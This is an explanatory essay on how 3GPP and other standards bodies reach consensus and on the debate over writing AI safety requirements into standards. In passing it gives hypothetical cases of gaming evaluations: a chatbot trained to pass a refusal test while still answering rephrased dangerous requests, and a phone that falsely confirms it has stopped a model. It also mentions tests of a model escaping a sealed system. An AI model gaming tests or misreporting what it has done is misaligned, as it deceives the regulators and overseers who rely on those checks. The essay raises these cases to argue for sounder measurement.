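# Writing safety requirements for AI into technical standards: what 3GPP and other consensus bodies show

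## How standards bodies work and how 3GPP reaches a decision

A technical standard is a published description of how to make, measure or test something, precise enough that people working separately can build things that fit together or reach the same level of quality. Standards cover the size of A4 paper, the thread on a bolt and the radio signals that let a phone bought in Seoul work in Lisbon. Governments write some standards, but committees of companies, public agencies and individual experts write most of them. These committees usually work by consensus, which means roughly that they discuss a proposal until no serious objections remain.

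Legislators can require an AI system to be accurate or robust, but a company that wants to comply, or an inspector who wants to check, needs a specific quantity, a way to measure it and a pass mark. Other industries have long relied on standards bodies to write such requirements, and the European Union has chosen the same approach for its AI Act. The Third Generation Partnership Project (3GPP), which writes the specifications for mobile networks, has already faced part of this problem because its members build machine-learning components that must work with those of their competitors. A standards body's rules of procedure affect what it can put into a standard, because they determine who can take part and how many objectors it takes to block a decision.

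### Who writes standards

Standards bodies differ mainly in who counts as a member. In 3GPP, members are mostly companies: network operators, phone makers, chip designers and equipment vendors. Each company sends its own engineers and represents itself.

The members of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and its electrical counterpart, the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), are countries. Each country has one seat, filled by its national standards body. An engineer at a German company who wants to change an ISO text first has to persuade the German committee, which then takes a single German position into the international meeting. Members routinely vote, and a draft international standard passes if two-thirds of the participating members that vote approve it and no more than a quarter of all votes cast are negative. ISO and IEC run a joint committee on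 AI. Their European counterparts, CEN and CENELEC, are also organised by country, and their members must publish each adopted European standard at home and withdraw any conflicting national standard. The European Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for the standards that support the AI Act.

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) is a treaty-based United Nations agency. Governments are its full members, and companies can join its technical sectors. It calls its standards Recommendations. Even in this treaty body, the outcome of a study group's plan depends on the papers that members contribute, according to the working methods of ITU-T, the ITU's standardisation arm.

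The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which maintains the internet's protocols, has no formal membership, and anyone can join a mailing list and argue. Its participants often repeat a line from 1992 that rejects "kings, presidents and voting" in favour of rough consensus and running code. The chair decides whether there is rough consensus by judging the arguments rather than counting heads, and a bare majority of 51% does not qualify. According to *Two ways of deciding*, a chapter on the telecoms standards website What the Spec, one objector whose argument nobody has answered can hold up a decision, but twenty people who merely dislike a design cannot. Chairs sometimes gauge opinion by asking people to hum, because people tend to treat a show of hands as a vote.

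These types mix in practice. The European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) has companies as members, but the heads of national delegations adopt its statutes and rules of procedure, according to the Directives of ETSI (2026).

### Interoperability, safety and what makes a standard bind

3GPP mostly writes interoperability requirements. These specify what two products must both follow to work together, such as the shape of a plug and socket or the order in which a phone and a network exchange messages. If a manufacturer gets one wrong, the product fails in an obvious way and the manufacturer loses money.

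A safety requirement, such as one for the insulation on a plug, limits the harm that a product may do. A badly insulated plug fits the socket and powers the lamp as well as a good one, perhaps for years, and the person who eventually gets the shock may not be the person who bought it. Manufacturers therefore have less commercial reason to follow the standard, and there is more need for someone to check that they do. The distinction between safety and compatibility requirements is not perfectly clear. For example, limits on stray radio emissions protect other people's calls from a badly built phone that itself works fine. 3GPP writes such limits, but the people harmed when a phone exceeds them are the customers of other members, who notice and complain.

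Nearly all standards are formally voluntary, but they can become binding in practice. A law can refer to a standard. EU law, for example, presumes that a manufacturer who follows a harmonised standard has met the legal requirement. Buyers can require compliance by contract, as mobile operators routinely do when they order network equipment. Operators may also refuse to sell a phone that lacks a certificate from the Global Certification Forum, an industry scheme whose tests draw on 3GPP's. Finally, compliance can be technically necessary, because a phone that ignores 3GPP's signalling rules cannot make a call.

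The need for devices to interoperate gives companies a strong reason to follow 3GPP standards without any action by regulators, but it does very little to get them to meet safety requirements. A phone with an unsafe feature connects as well as any other, so a safety requirement depends on law, procurement or certification, even when it appears in the same document as the interoperability rules.

### How 3GPP is put together

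3GPP is a standing collaboration between seven regional standards organisations and is not a legal entity. Its members, which it calls Organizational Partners, are ETSI for Europe, ATIS for the United States, CCSA for China, TTA for Korea, TSDSI for India, and ARIB and TTC for Japan. Its rulebook is the Working Procedures of 3GPP (2025), which the partners last amended in January 2026.

A company takes part as an Individual Member, and to become one it must first join an Organizational Partner, one of seven regional bodies. It must also commit to contributing to the work and to using the results as far as feasible. Industry associations can join as Market Representation Partners, which advise on what the market wants. Observers may submit papers for information but may not propose changes to a specification, and guests may only attend and read. There is no category for the public, so a consumer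 group or university that wanted a say would have to join one of the regional bodies and attend meetings alongside the vendors.

3GPP works on three levels. Working groups draft the technical text. The next level up has three Technical Specification Groups, one for the radio network (TSG RAN), one for services and overall architecture (TSG SA) and one for the core network and terminals (TSG CT). These groups hold meetings called plenaries, where they approve the text and decide what work may start. The top level is the Project Co-ordination Group, where the regional Organizational Partners sit. It formally adopts new work, hears appeals and amends the Working Procedures. Each partner has one vote there, and a proposal needs 71% of the votes cast, so five votes are enough when all seven partners vote.

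The chairs of the plenaries and working groups are employees of member companies, and members elect them for two-year terms. Chairs must run meetings impartially, which matters a great deal because the chair decides when a meeting has reached consensus.

### A proposal from first idea to regional standard

Suppose a few companies want a new rule requiring a phone to stop using a machine-learning model when a base station (the network's radio node) orders it to, and to confirm that it has stopped. The rule is invented, but it would go through the usual process.

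The companies begin with a work item description, a short form that gives the title, the intended output, the other specifications that the work would affect, and a schedule. At least four Individual Members must put their names to it, and 3GPP expects them to do some of the work. The form also names a rapporteur, who is accountable for progress. Four is a small number in an organisation with hundreds of members, and the article that sets this minimum does not require the four to belong to separate corporate groups. Since a large company may hold several memberships, it could in principle supply all four names. The rule does stop a firm with a single membership from starting work alone.

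3GPP members can bring the form for a proposed item to a working group or to a plenary. A working group can study and improve the proposal, but only the plenary can authorise work to start, as What the Spec's *Work Items and Study Items* explains. Once the plenary approves the item, it goes into the work programme with a "new" flag, which stays until the end of the following month. The Project Co-ordination Group then adopts the item unless a member or partner raises a substantial objection. If work later stalls, typically for six months, the plenary must consider stopping the item.

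When a proposal is uncertain, 3GPP first approves a study item, a category it added to its working methods in 2005. A study item leads to a technical report on feasibility, while a work item leads to new or amended specifications. Manufacturers have no duty to act on a report, even one that contains hundreds of pages of simulations and supports the idea. Small improvements can skip the study stage. If a change affects only one or a few specifications and one or a few groups, members can submit it directly as a change request, without a separate work item description.

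Before each meeting, companies upload papers, called contributions, with arguments, simulation results and proposed wording. A busy topic can draw dozens of papers, too many for several hundred people to negotiate from at once, so the chair asks one delegate to act as moderator. The moderator reads them all, lists which company holds which view, and drafts a compromise sentence. Delegates criticize the draft, often in side sessions that run into the evening, and the moderator revises it. If a version meets no sustained objection, the chair reads it out and the minutes record it as an agreement. A specification consists of hundreds of these small agreements, and groups are very reluctant to reopen one because later agreements depend on it. Delegates also settle some matters by email between meetings, where silence counts as agreement, so people who miss an email can lose their chance to object.

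If the study ends well, the plenary approves a work item and the group writes binding text, in which the word "shall" marks an obligation. For the invented rule, the text would come in three layers:

- A core requirement says what the equipment must do. On receiving the command, the phone shall stop using the model and shall report that it has stopped.
- A performance requirement says how well, under stated conditions. The phone might have to respond within a fixed number of milliseconds in at least 95 of 100 attempts, at a given signal strength.
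- A conformance test is the procedure that settles whether a particular phone complies. A laboratory connects the phone to a simulated base station, sends the command the prescribed number of times, and counts.

Different working groups write these layers. In the radio network, one group (RAN4) sets the radio and performance requirements, and another (RAN5) turns requirements into tests for devices, usually some time later. A specification can therefore contain a core requirement before anyone has agreed how to test it. That is tolerable for interoperability, because the problem becomes obvious when products fail to work together. But a rule like the one about switching off a model gets most of its value from the test. A phone could send the confirmation and keep running the model, and it would still pass a test that only counted confirmations.

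The new text usually has to go into an existing specification. Once a plenary has approved a specification, it comes under change control, which means 3GPP accepts technical changes only through a change request that marks the exact words to insert or delete and gives the reason. The request goes first to the working group with primary responsibility for that specification. In 3GPP's terms, the working group "agrees" a change request, subject to confirmation by a higher body, and the plenary "approves" it, which makes the decision final.

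At that point the document is still a 3GPP specification. It formally becomes a standard when the Organizational Partners convert it, each publishing it under its own name and number. They promise to use their best endeavours to do so promptly. Under the Working Procedures, they should leave the technical content unchanged, though they may add non-technical parts and descriptions of the options they have selected. Requirements specific to one country's or region's regulator follow a separate rule. A sentence that a moderator drafted thus becomes part of European, American and Chinese standards with the same technical content.

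### Consensus, and what happens without it

3GPP defines consensus as general agreement without "sustained opposition to substantial issues" from any important group with an interest in the matter. The definition also requires a process that tries to take everyone's views into account and reconcile conflicting arguments, but it does not require unanimity. The wording follows ISO and IEC's general definition.

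Three adjectives in that definition leave room for judgement. The chair has to decide, without a formula, whether opposition is sustained or only needs recording in the minutes, whether the issue is substantial, and whether the objector is an important part of the interests concerned. A large chip maker that objects for three meetings running will plainly count, and a small firm that objects once may not, but the chair has discretion over the cases in between.

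When discussion does not settle a matter, the rules encourage informal methods such as a show of hands. If those fail too, the chair can call a vote. A proposal passes with 71% of the votes cast, excluding abstentions. A vote at a meeting is valid only if at least 30% of the members on the group's voting list take part. In a group with 200 voting members, a proposal can therefore pass with 43 votes, just over a fifth of the list, if only the minimum of 60 members vote.

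The chair must phrase each question positively, as something the group shall do. If the choice is between options A and B, the chair splits it into two questions and picks the order. The group votes on the first option, and votes on the second only if the first fails. If both fail, nothing changes.

Each member has one vote, whatever its size, but since 2024 there has been a cap on how many affiliates of one corporate group can vote in the same ballot. A member can cast proxy votes for up to five others if it has a letter of authority from each. Article 26 excludes proxies from the quorum, but the formula in Annex H counts a proxy if the member that gave it has a delegate checked in at the meeting. Members can also vote by correspondence over 30 days, with no quorum.

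The right to vote depends on attendance. A member loses it after missing three ordinary face-to-face meetings of a group in a row, or two ordinary meetings in a row if at least one was online. To regain it, the member must attend either two face-to-face meetings with fewer than three missed in between, or three consecutive ordinary meetings of either kind. 3GPP Highlights, the partnership's magazine, describes commitment as a founding principle and attendance as the way members show it. The rule seems a fair way to keep out companies that would send many people for a single vote and then leave, but it also means that influence requires money for travel.

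People who follow a face-to-face meeting online cannot vote or raise objections. Given the definition of consensus, being unable to object is probably the more important restriction, because votes are rare and objections are routine. A member that cannot afford to send someone therefore loses its main way of getting the others to listen. It can ask a friendly company to speak for it or, in exceptional cases, ask the chair to introduce its papers, though the chair may refuse.

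A member that opposes a chair's ruling on a vote can appeal to the Project Co-ordination Group, but the ruling stands in the meantime. A member that thinks a chair is biased can object in the chair's group, have the objection minuted, and then appeal to the Project Co-ordination Group. Members must exhaust these appeals before taking 3GPP, its officials or its partners to court.

3GPP's *Elections and Technical Votes* lists 17 ballots on technical matters between March 2021 and May 2025, some of them pairs of questions put at the same meeting. The other entries, well over a hundred, are elections of chairs and vice chairs. None of the 17 names a radio network group, though competition over patents and performance is as fierce there as anywhere. This is probably because radio engineers expect a vote to be slow and hard to win, so they settle their disagreements beforehand with a compromise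 everyone can accept. Texts made this way tend to contain options and to leave the hardest question to each manufacturer.

### Working agreements

Since 2009, 3GPP has had a procedure for the awkward case in which nearly everyone wants one thing and a few members will not give way. It goes like this:

1. The group fails to reach consensus. A substantial majority prefers one approach, and a small minority keeps up its opposition.
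2. The chair declares a working agreement in favour of the majority's approach. The meeting report records it, 3GPP lists it on a public web page, and work on that approach carries on at once.
3. 3GPP sets the meeting at which a vote could take place: the next one of the working group or of its parent plenary, whichever comes first, skipping any meeting less than 14 days away.
4. Any member organisation can challenge the agreement up to seven days before that meeting, by telling the chair of the group that would vote. The web page shows who has challenged. If nobody does, the agreement stands and the issue is closed.
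5. After a challenge, the group votes. The usual 71% applies, but with no quorum. If the agreement reaches 71%, it stands.
6. If it falls short, the group has to undo every change it made on the strength of the agreement and go back to looking for consensus.

A challenger can withdraw at any point, and if the last challenge goes after the deadline has passed, the agreement stands without a vote.

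A working agreement shifts the burden to the objectors. Under plain consensus, a stubborn minority wins by continuing to say no. Under a working agreement, it has to put its name on a public page and then find enough votes to keep the majority below 71%, while the majority's design becomes more established with every week of drafting. An IETF chair is supposed to ask whether anyone has answered the objection, whereas a 3GPP challenge vote only counts how many members share it. Counting votes is a reasonable way to settle which of two message formats to adopt, but it seems less suitable when a single member has spotted a hazard that the others would rather not pay to remove.

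3GPP groups use the procedure regularly but not often. By December 2024 the numbering of working agreements had reached 66. In August 2024 the chair of SA2, the architecture group, declared one on the conclusions of a study about saving energy in 5G networks. 3GPP's *TSG Working Agreements* records that somebody challenged it and the plenary confirmed it by vote the next month. In the same week as the SA2 declaration, SA4, the speech and media group, made one about the structure of its audio sub-group. Somebody challenged that one too, and the members found a compromise. The possibility of a challenge is routine enough that 3GPP's *SP 110 Agenda*, for a later plenary, sets aside an early item for challenges and technical votes that members have asked for in advance.

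### One plenary in figures

TSG SA held its 112th plenary, SA#112, in Singapore from 9 to 12 June 2026. The chair came from Intel and the three vice chairs from China Mobile, LG Electronics and Deutsche Telekom. According to the secretary's draft report, cited in What the Spec's *Why a group of groups needs a meeting of its own*, 568 people registered, 110 of them to follow online, and 365 checked in. Sending more delegates doesn't give a company more votes, because it has one vote per membership even with ten delegates in the room.

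The meeting had 346 documents to deal with between Tuesday afternoon and Friday afternoon. They contained 689 change requests to 114 specifications, too many to debate one by one. Most of the requests came in packs, and the plenary decides on each pack as a whole. One approval covered 23 separate corrections. The plenary also approved 30 new work and study items and 26 finished specifications and reports.

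The five largest contributors were all working groups, which together supplied 225 of the plenary's 346 documents. What the Spec's *Inside one plenary* counts 199 documents as approved, 68 as noted (read, with no decision taken) and 60 as revised, with a handful postponed, merged or withdrawn. None was marked "not pursued", the term 3GPP uses instead of "rejected". Opponents of a text have usually had their chance to stop it in a working group, months before it reaches the plenary. Anyone who wanted to get a safety requirement into a 3GPP specification, or keep one out, would need to take part in the working group.

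3GPP's rules allow a vote whenever consensus fails, and the same plenary had voted on the energy-saving study less than two years before this meeting. *What the Spec* therefore goes too far when it concludes from the meeting that a plenary cannot outvote anybody. The draft report does lack a vote count, and at one contested point it records only that Qualcomm objected.

One work item proposed at SA#112 involved training an AI model for speech, which requires a dataset. It was unclear who would be legally responsible for the dataset, and whether 3GPP, which is not a legal entity, could be involved with it at all. The plenary approved the work item without resolving these questions and asked its chair to inform the Project Co-ordination Group about them.

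## Three views on writing AI safety requirements into standards

3GPP approved work on training a speech model before anyone had settled who would be responsible for the data. Some writers on AI governance think committees like 3GPP's are still the best place to write safety requirements for AI. Others object that companies dominate these committees, or that nobody yet knows how to measure the properties those requirements would specify.

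The hypothetical rule from earlier requires a phone to stop using a machine-learning model on command, within a set time, in at least 95 of 100 attempts. Someone who trusts standards bodies would say that engineers from rival firms are the people who know how quickly a phone can respond. Someone who worries about corporate control would ask who decided that five failures in a hundred were acceptable. Someone who doubts the measurements would point out that a phone could pass by confirming that it had stopped using the model while continuing to use it.

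### Standards bodies as the right venue

In *Standards for AI Governance*, a report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Cihon (2019) worries that countries will compete for AI companies by regulating them lightly. National rules cannot fully solve this, because a company can move or threaten to. Cihon therefore looks to bodies that already write global standards, and prefers the joint AI committee of ISO and IEC to the IEEE, an engineers' association.

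Expertise is one reason to write AI safety requirements into standards. A researcher on a standards committee can change the text of a rule while keeping their research job, whereas politicians may ignore the advice of one who testifies to a parliament or sits on a UN expert group. The committees expect people to back their objections with technical arguments, and they have long experience in getting experts who disagree to settle on a text. Cihon thinks this would help with AI, where someone has to decide which research is mature enough to go into a standard.

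Standards also cross borders more easily than laws do. World Trade Organization rules require member states to use international standards for products where suitable ones exist. Governments cite standards in regulations and purchasing contracts, and multinational companies require their suppliers to meet them. If one large market makes a standard compulsory, companies that sell there have a reason to follow it everywhere, and then to lobby other governments to impose it on their competitors. DuPont similarly pressed for a global ban on ozone-depleting chemicals after the United States regulated them.

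Cihon's best evidence that firms will accept real costs is ISO 14001, a standard for how companies manage their effect on the environment. By 2017 it had over 360,000 certifications in 171 countries, although certification can cost more than $100,000 per facility. This is weaker evidence about AI safety than it looks, because ISO 14001 sets no limit on emissions and a certified factory can still pollute. Cihon concedes that the standard has not solved the larger environmental problems and expects standards to be only part of the answer for AI.

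The report's most useful idea is to use game theory to explain the difference between interoperability and safety requirements. With what Cihon calls a network standard, such as Wi-Fi, each firm does best by following the standard if the others do. This is a coordination game, and no one has to enforce the standard. With an enforced standard, such as a pollution limit, each firm saves money by ignoring the rule whatever the others do, although everyone is worse off if they all ignore it. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and the standard works only if a regulator, a customer or a certifier makes violations expensive. Most AI safety requirements are of the enforced kind, so the need to interoperate gives firms little reason to follow them.

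Wasi, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, try to give developers some of the same incentive to share safety information that interoperability gives them to follow technical standards. They want every AI system to come with a machine-readable file, in a fixed format, that reports its bias, energy use and data sources. Each country would set the acceptable figures in law, while the standard would specify how developers measure and report them. Their precedent is the software bill of materials, a list of a program's components. A US executive order and government purchasing rules made it a practical necessity for suppliers, without any treaty.

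Supporters also like standards because a committee can revise them without waiting for a legislature. Standards bodies review their documents every few years, as the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (2025) notes. Wasi and colleagues would split their standard into modules with version numbers so that it can change with the technology. Business groups have a further reason to favor international standards, which the International Chamber of Commerce's *AI governance and standards* (2025) presents as a way to support many national approaches as those approaches diverge.

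In 2019 Cihon complained that the leading AI labs were missing from standards work, but they have since moved closer to it. In *FMF Comments on NIST Outline of Draft TEVV Standard* (2025), the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit that AI companies support, welcomed a US government outline for a standard on testing AI. The American National Standards Institute (ANSI) then announced a consensus project on the most advanced general-purpose models in *Help Shape Standards for Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026). An ANSI-accredited committee is running the project, which covers risks such as models helping with cyberattacks or biological weapons. Chris Meserole, the Forum's executive director, says the standard will keep risk management in step with the technology. Rohit Israni, who chairs the committee's AI group, calls standardisation a bridge between innovation and public trust.

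Advocates of AI standards disagree about who should write them. Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, argues for independent standard-setters and auditors in place of a regulator under White House control. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly plan their own organisation, modelled on the body through which US brokerage firms regulate themselves. According to Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, the organisation would set standards for testing models before release, reporting incidents and certifying auditors, with no government oversight. Cihon counts the legitimacy of international standards bodies as an advantage over closed self-regulation, so his argument does not extend to this plan.

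### Who decides how much harm is acceptable

The European Commission published its draft AI Act in April 2021. That summer, Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021), in *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, called the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC arguably the most important actors in the draft Act, although its text never mentioned them. The draft stated its requirements in broad terms. Companies could interpret these terms themselves, they argued, but in practice would follow a harmonised standard because doing so would be cheaper and legally safer. Whoever wrote the standard would therefore be making most of the real rules.

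This matters more because the rules are not purely technical. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius argue that even an ordinary safety standard contains value judgements, because the people writing it have to choose a threshold of acceptable risk under uncertainty. An engineer can estimate that a hiring system wrongly rejects 3% of qualified applicants from one group and 2% from another, but has no special authority on whether that gap is tolerable. Democracies normally leave such questions to legislators and courts. The European Parliament, however, has no binding veto over a harmonised standard, and consumer organisations lack the money and experience to take much part in writing one. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius thought the arrangement might even be an unlawful delegation of public rule-making power to private bodies.

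CEN and CENELEC do not publish the membership of JTC 21, their joint committee on AI. For *Bias baked in* (2025), Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that monitors business lobbying, searched LinkedIn and other online sources and found 143 people who appeared to take part in the committee. Of these, 54 worked for corporations and 24 for consultancies, together 55% of the total. Another 23 came from universities and think tanks, and 13 from civil society.

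These figures are rough. The Commission put the number of experts at more than 200, so the sample missed many of them, and it may overrepresent consultants, who probably have more reason than most to advertise their committee work on LinkedIn. Without the consultancies, the corporate share falls to 38%. Even then, companies outnumber civil society by about four to one, and the Commission acknowledged that industry supplies most of the participants.

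A head count may also understate the imbalance. A large company with offices in several countries can join several national committees, each of which helps decide its country's position. One expert told Corporate Europe Observatory that he or she had heard people from seven countries voice much the same opinion, then realised they all had the same line manager. Membership fees and travel keep many smaller organisations out. Those that join may need a long time to learn the procedures, and one participant from a non-profit waited nine months just for access to documents.

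The Commission responds that standards are highly technical and need industry's input, and that civil society has more experts here than in standards work for other safety laws. Its *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) also describes transparency as a key principle and cites the code of conduct that binds all participants. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, that code forbids participants to reveal who else was at a meeting. Adam Leon Smith gives a better reply from inside the standards world in *Navigating the AI Act standards maze*. He says that JTC 21, with hundreds of experts from 35 countries, has the largest and most inclusive structure that anyone in the field has seen. That may well be right, but an unusually open standards committee can still be a poor substitute for a parliament.

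Critics also object that committees tend to turn questions of rights into procedures. Natalia Giorgi of the European Trade Union Confederation asks how anyone can translate human rights into a technical standard. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties gives the example of a standard that prescribes steps for finding and reducing bias in data. A company can carry out every step, comply with the law, and still sell a system that discriminates. Sebastian Hallensleben, who chaired JTC 21, agreed that a focus on process can make it harder to enforce an outcome.

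The way a standard defines its terms can also change what it requires. The Commission says that ISO's standard for managing AI uses "risk" to mean risk to the organisation, while the AI Act uses it to mean risk to people's health, safety and rights. An expert who sits on both the ISO/IEC and the European committee told Corporate Europe Observatory that firms could have used the ISO definition to weigh people's rights against profit.

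Few of these critics want to abolish standards bodies. In the University of Birmingham's *European technical standard-setting process open to influence by industry players, experts warn*, the law professor Karen Yeung and the consultant Patricia Shaw propose that standards bodies keep the work on interoperability and minimum levels of health and safety. The Commission would oversee the drafting, through instruments called common specifications, where a product affects many groups whose interests conflict with the provider's, or where protecting them attracts serious political disagreement.

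The proposal works well for a hiring system, which is plainly a matter for the Commission. It is less clear how the proposal applies to a requirement that a model must not help anyone make a biological weapon. That requirement concerns health and safety, and hardly anyone has a legitimate interest in opposing it, so the worry about contested values has less force. But somebody still has to decide how small the chance of such help must be and how much a developer must spend to reduce it, and the developer has an obvious interest in those decisions.

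### Whether it is too early

Even a perfectly representative committee would need something to measure. For *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, Roberts and Ziosi (2025) interviewed 50 people who write or use AI standards. They concluded that bodies such as ISO should not take on the newest technical problems, which they call "leading-edge" issues, as opposed to "trailing-edge" issues on which experts have already converged. Their case study was bias in large language models, the systems behind chatbots.

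Bias in a simple classifier is fairly well understood. If a program sorts job applicants into "interview" and "reject", a tester can count the results for each group and compare them. A chatbot produces text instead of a decision, and people use it for thousands of purposes, so it is unclear what the tester should count. Developers also update models often, and some interviewees thought a certificate might lose its value soon after a company received it. An ISO standard takes 18 to 36 months to write. Roberts and Ziosi observe that a manufacturer can build and test a shipping container from a standard that gives its dimensions and performance requirements. No comparable document would be enough for an advanced AI system at present, partly because some of the system's relevant properties may show up only after people start using it.

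Smith, who otherwise defends the European committee, similarly says of its delays that the EU has asked for standards in areas where there is no state of the art to write down. The Oxford Martin memo describes international standards as a record of practices developed over decades. By that description, a committee writing standards for the newest models has very little to record.

A committee with a deadline and no good measure of safety can choose a poor one. Suppose it counts a chatbot as safe from misuse if the chatbot refuses at least 99% of 1,000 listed dangerous requests. Developers will train their models on requests like those on the list. A model may then pass the test but still answer a dangerous request when a user rephrases it or splits it into harmless-looking steps. The certificate would give the regulator little evidence of safety but would still give the company a legal defence.

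Another difficulty is the amount of testing that statistical evidence requires. *Embodied AI* (2025), which concerns robots and other machines that AI controls, observes that classical safety evaluation, with its repeatable and exhaustive tests, fits poorly when a machine works in changing real-world conditions. Developers increasingly rely on statistical evidence instead. To be 95% confident that a system fails less than once in 10,000 uses, a tester needs about 30,000 trials without a single failure. The calculation assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use, and the tester may have to start again after an update.

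The committee's other option is to standardise paperwork by requiring companies to keep a register of risks, appoint someone to review it and document their tests. A company can do all of this and still have a dangerous model. This may worry other sceptics more than it worries Roberts and Ziosi, who recommend that standards bodies concentrate on management and process standards, which age slowly and which an auditor can certify. They would leave detailed test methods to government AI safety institutes and industry consortia, which can move faster and would work with standards bodies as informal partners.

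Their advice rests on one case study, which they say they did not design to be representative. It also rests on bias, where people disagree about both the goal and how to measure it. The goal is clearer for a test of whether a model can escape a sealed computer system. Their solution is also hard to reconcile with the complaints about corporate control, because companies can usually dominate an industry consortium more easily than ISO. They do give a reason to keep the older bodies involved: without outside pressure, firms have little incentive to write strict safety rules for themselves.

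Waiting also has a downside, since companies keep releasing models in the meantime. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on safety cases, notes that the most advanced AI lacks relevant standards like carmakers' ISO 26262. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. A developer that writes one has to choose its own measures and defend them, so it can start before a committee has agreed on a test. But reviewing a safety case is harder than checking a number against a pass mark.

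Standards bodies are already working on AI testing. Z/Yen's *James Gealy On AI Safety Standards For Frontier Models* (2026) introduces Gealy, who works for the non-profit SaferAI, as the editor of an ISO/IEC document on benchmarks and red teaming (attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses) for language models. Roberts and Ziosi would give work much like this to someone other than standards bodies. Gealy's role is also slight evidence against the claim that companies always write the standards. A sensible middle course may be for a committee to standardise how to run and report a test, and to set the pass mark only once people know what a good score indicates. The file that Wasi and colleagues propose works roughly like this.

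### Where the three views part

The three camps agree on a fair amount. Cihon accepts that safety standards need outside enforcement, Yeung and Shaw would leave basic health and safety to standards bodies, and Roberts and Ziosi want those bodies to keep writing management standards. They disagree about who controls the outcome, whether consensus bodies keep costly protections, whether anyone can test AI components, and whether lessons from radio apply to AI. Better evidence could narrow all four disagreements, but it cannot settle how much risk is acceptable.

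Attendance figures are poor evidence of control, because a person can attend for years without changing a sentence of a standard. Counts of leadership have the same weakness. Xinhua's *China leads development of 78 international standards on AI* (2026) reports a Chinese regulator's figure for the standards it has led or coordinated, which is evidence of effort and access but not of whether the texts favour China. Tracing individual clauses from first draft to publication would be more informative. The critics are right if large companies' drafts come through nearly unchanged or their objections reliably block a clause, but have overstated their case if proposals from consumer groups and small firms often survive those companies' opposition. A researcher can attempt this tracing for 3GPP, where companies' papers are public, but CEN and CENELEC's confidentiality rules make it much harder.

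One could test whether consensus keeps costly protections by looking at cases where members knew about a hazard and had a workable fix that would cost them money and win them no customers. In each case, one would check whether the fix became mandatory, became optional or disappeared. ISO 14001 is not quite such a case, because firms choose to adopt it and doing so improves their reputation. One of Corporate Europe Observatory's anonymous experts said that ISO and IEC's AI standards often contain recommendations instead of requirements because requirements cost industry a lot of money. Critics would predict this, but it is one person's account. A good test would also compare how well legislators handled the same hazard, since companies lobby them too.

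The dispute about testing is the easiest to investigate by experiment. Several laboratories could independently run the same test on the same model and see whether their results agree. They could then check whether the scores predict what goes wrong in real use, and whether they still do after developers have trained for the test. A measure that passed all three checks would be ready for a standard. Success with a narrow component, such as one that compresses a radio signal, would show that testers can sometimes judge a learned system without knowing how it works, but not that they can do so for a general-purpose model, which has no single correct output to compare against.

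NIST, the US standards agency, has sketched a way to evaluate whether an AI standard meets its goals, which include minimising harm and promoting innovation and public trust. Such evaluations would help with the disputes about testing and about costly protections, because a standard can be well written and widely adopted without changing how many people get hurt.

Radio's lessons depend on products needing to connect with each other. Roberts and Ziosi think that advanced AI mostly lacks this need and is "not like a rail gauge", because one company's chatbot works well without another's. They report that OpenAI and several other AI companies had largely stayed out of formal standards work, and that this lack of need was one suggested reason. Shared interfaces that AI companies could not ignore would be evidence that radio's lessons do apply, for example if their systems increasingly had to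 exchange instructions with rivals' systems. A safety requirement would also have to be attachable to the interface, so that a product that broke the requirement failed to connect. It would also be evidence if buyers began to refuse AI systems that lacked a standard safety file, as US government purchasers did with the software bill of materials, because purchasing rules would then create the pressure that interoperability creates in radio.

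## How companies gain influence in 3GPP

3GPP members rarely vote on technical questions, so large companies get most of their influence from work done before any vote. They write papers, send engineers to every session, draft the compromise wording and find allies early. Their ability to block a proposal in a vote also matters, mainly because other members know about it and take it into account when drafting.

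### Papers, people and the wording of options

3GPP has no laboratory of its own, so its groups rely on the arguments and simulations that companies submit. A company that submits a paper on every agenda item can expect moderators to list its preferred option each time, and its simulations become part of the evidence. 3GPP's *TDocs (written contributions) at meeting*, a list for a radio group's October 2016 meeting, contains long runs of consecutive papers from Huawei and its chip subsidiary HiSilicon, on topics ranging from congestion between connected cars to the reports that phones send about the radio channel.

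Submitting many papers only helps a company if the group discusses them. Chairs have a lot of say over which papers get priority, as an ABI Research analyst explains in RCR Wireless' *Analyst Angle*, and some have prioritized papers signed by several companies. A small firm can get its idea discussed by persuading a larger one to co-sign, though it will probably have to change the idea first.

Companies also need enough people to cover simultaneous meetings. During one week in Maastricht in August 2024, more than 1,900 experts took part in 16 working groups, according to 3GPP. A firm with two engineers there could follow only two meetings at a time. Under 3GPP's *Working Procedures* (2025), a delegate may observe a neighbouring meeting but must register for it before presenting a paper or formally objecting. A firm with a specialist in every meeting can object to any proposal it dislikes,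 while a smaller firm has to guess in advance which meetings will produce proposals it opposes.

Writing the text that others debate is probably the most valuable job open to an ordinary delegate. A rapporteur often helps set the scope of a work item, which limits the questions the group can take up. The moderator who drafts the compromise on a topic usually works for a company with a stake in it. ZTE supplied the moderator for 3GPP's *FL summary#1 for 6G channel coding* (2026), and Apple supplied the moderator for *FL summary #2 for AI 11.4.1 on Control Channel Coding* (2025).

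Suppose a group is discussing a hypothetical rule that a phone must stop using a machine-learning model on command. Eight companies want it to stop within 10 milliseconds, six want 100, and three want no time limit. The moderator could ask the group to choose between 10 and 100, which drops the option of no limit without saying so. Or the moderator could propose that the phone "shall stop within X milliseconds", with X to be decided later. That would establish that there is a limit but postpone choosing the number, which determines how strict the rule is. Both proposals are fair summaries of the discussion. A moderator can't steer the outcome very far this way, because the other companies read every draft and can object to it.

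### Chairs and the limits on them

Companies compete for chair posts because chairs judge consensus and declare working agreements. In *Competition for SDO leadership positions*, Baron and Kanevskaia quote Christopher Krebs, then head of the US cybersecurity agency, who told the Senate that Huawei and China Mobile staff in such posts might be able to steer standards towards their employers. His statement is not evidence that any chair has done so.

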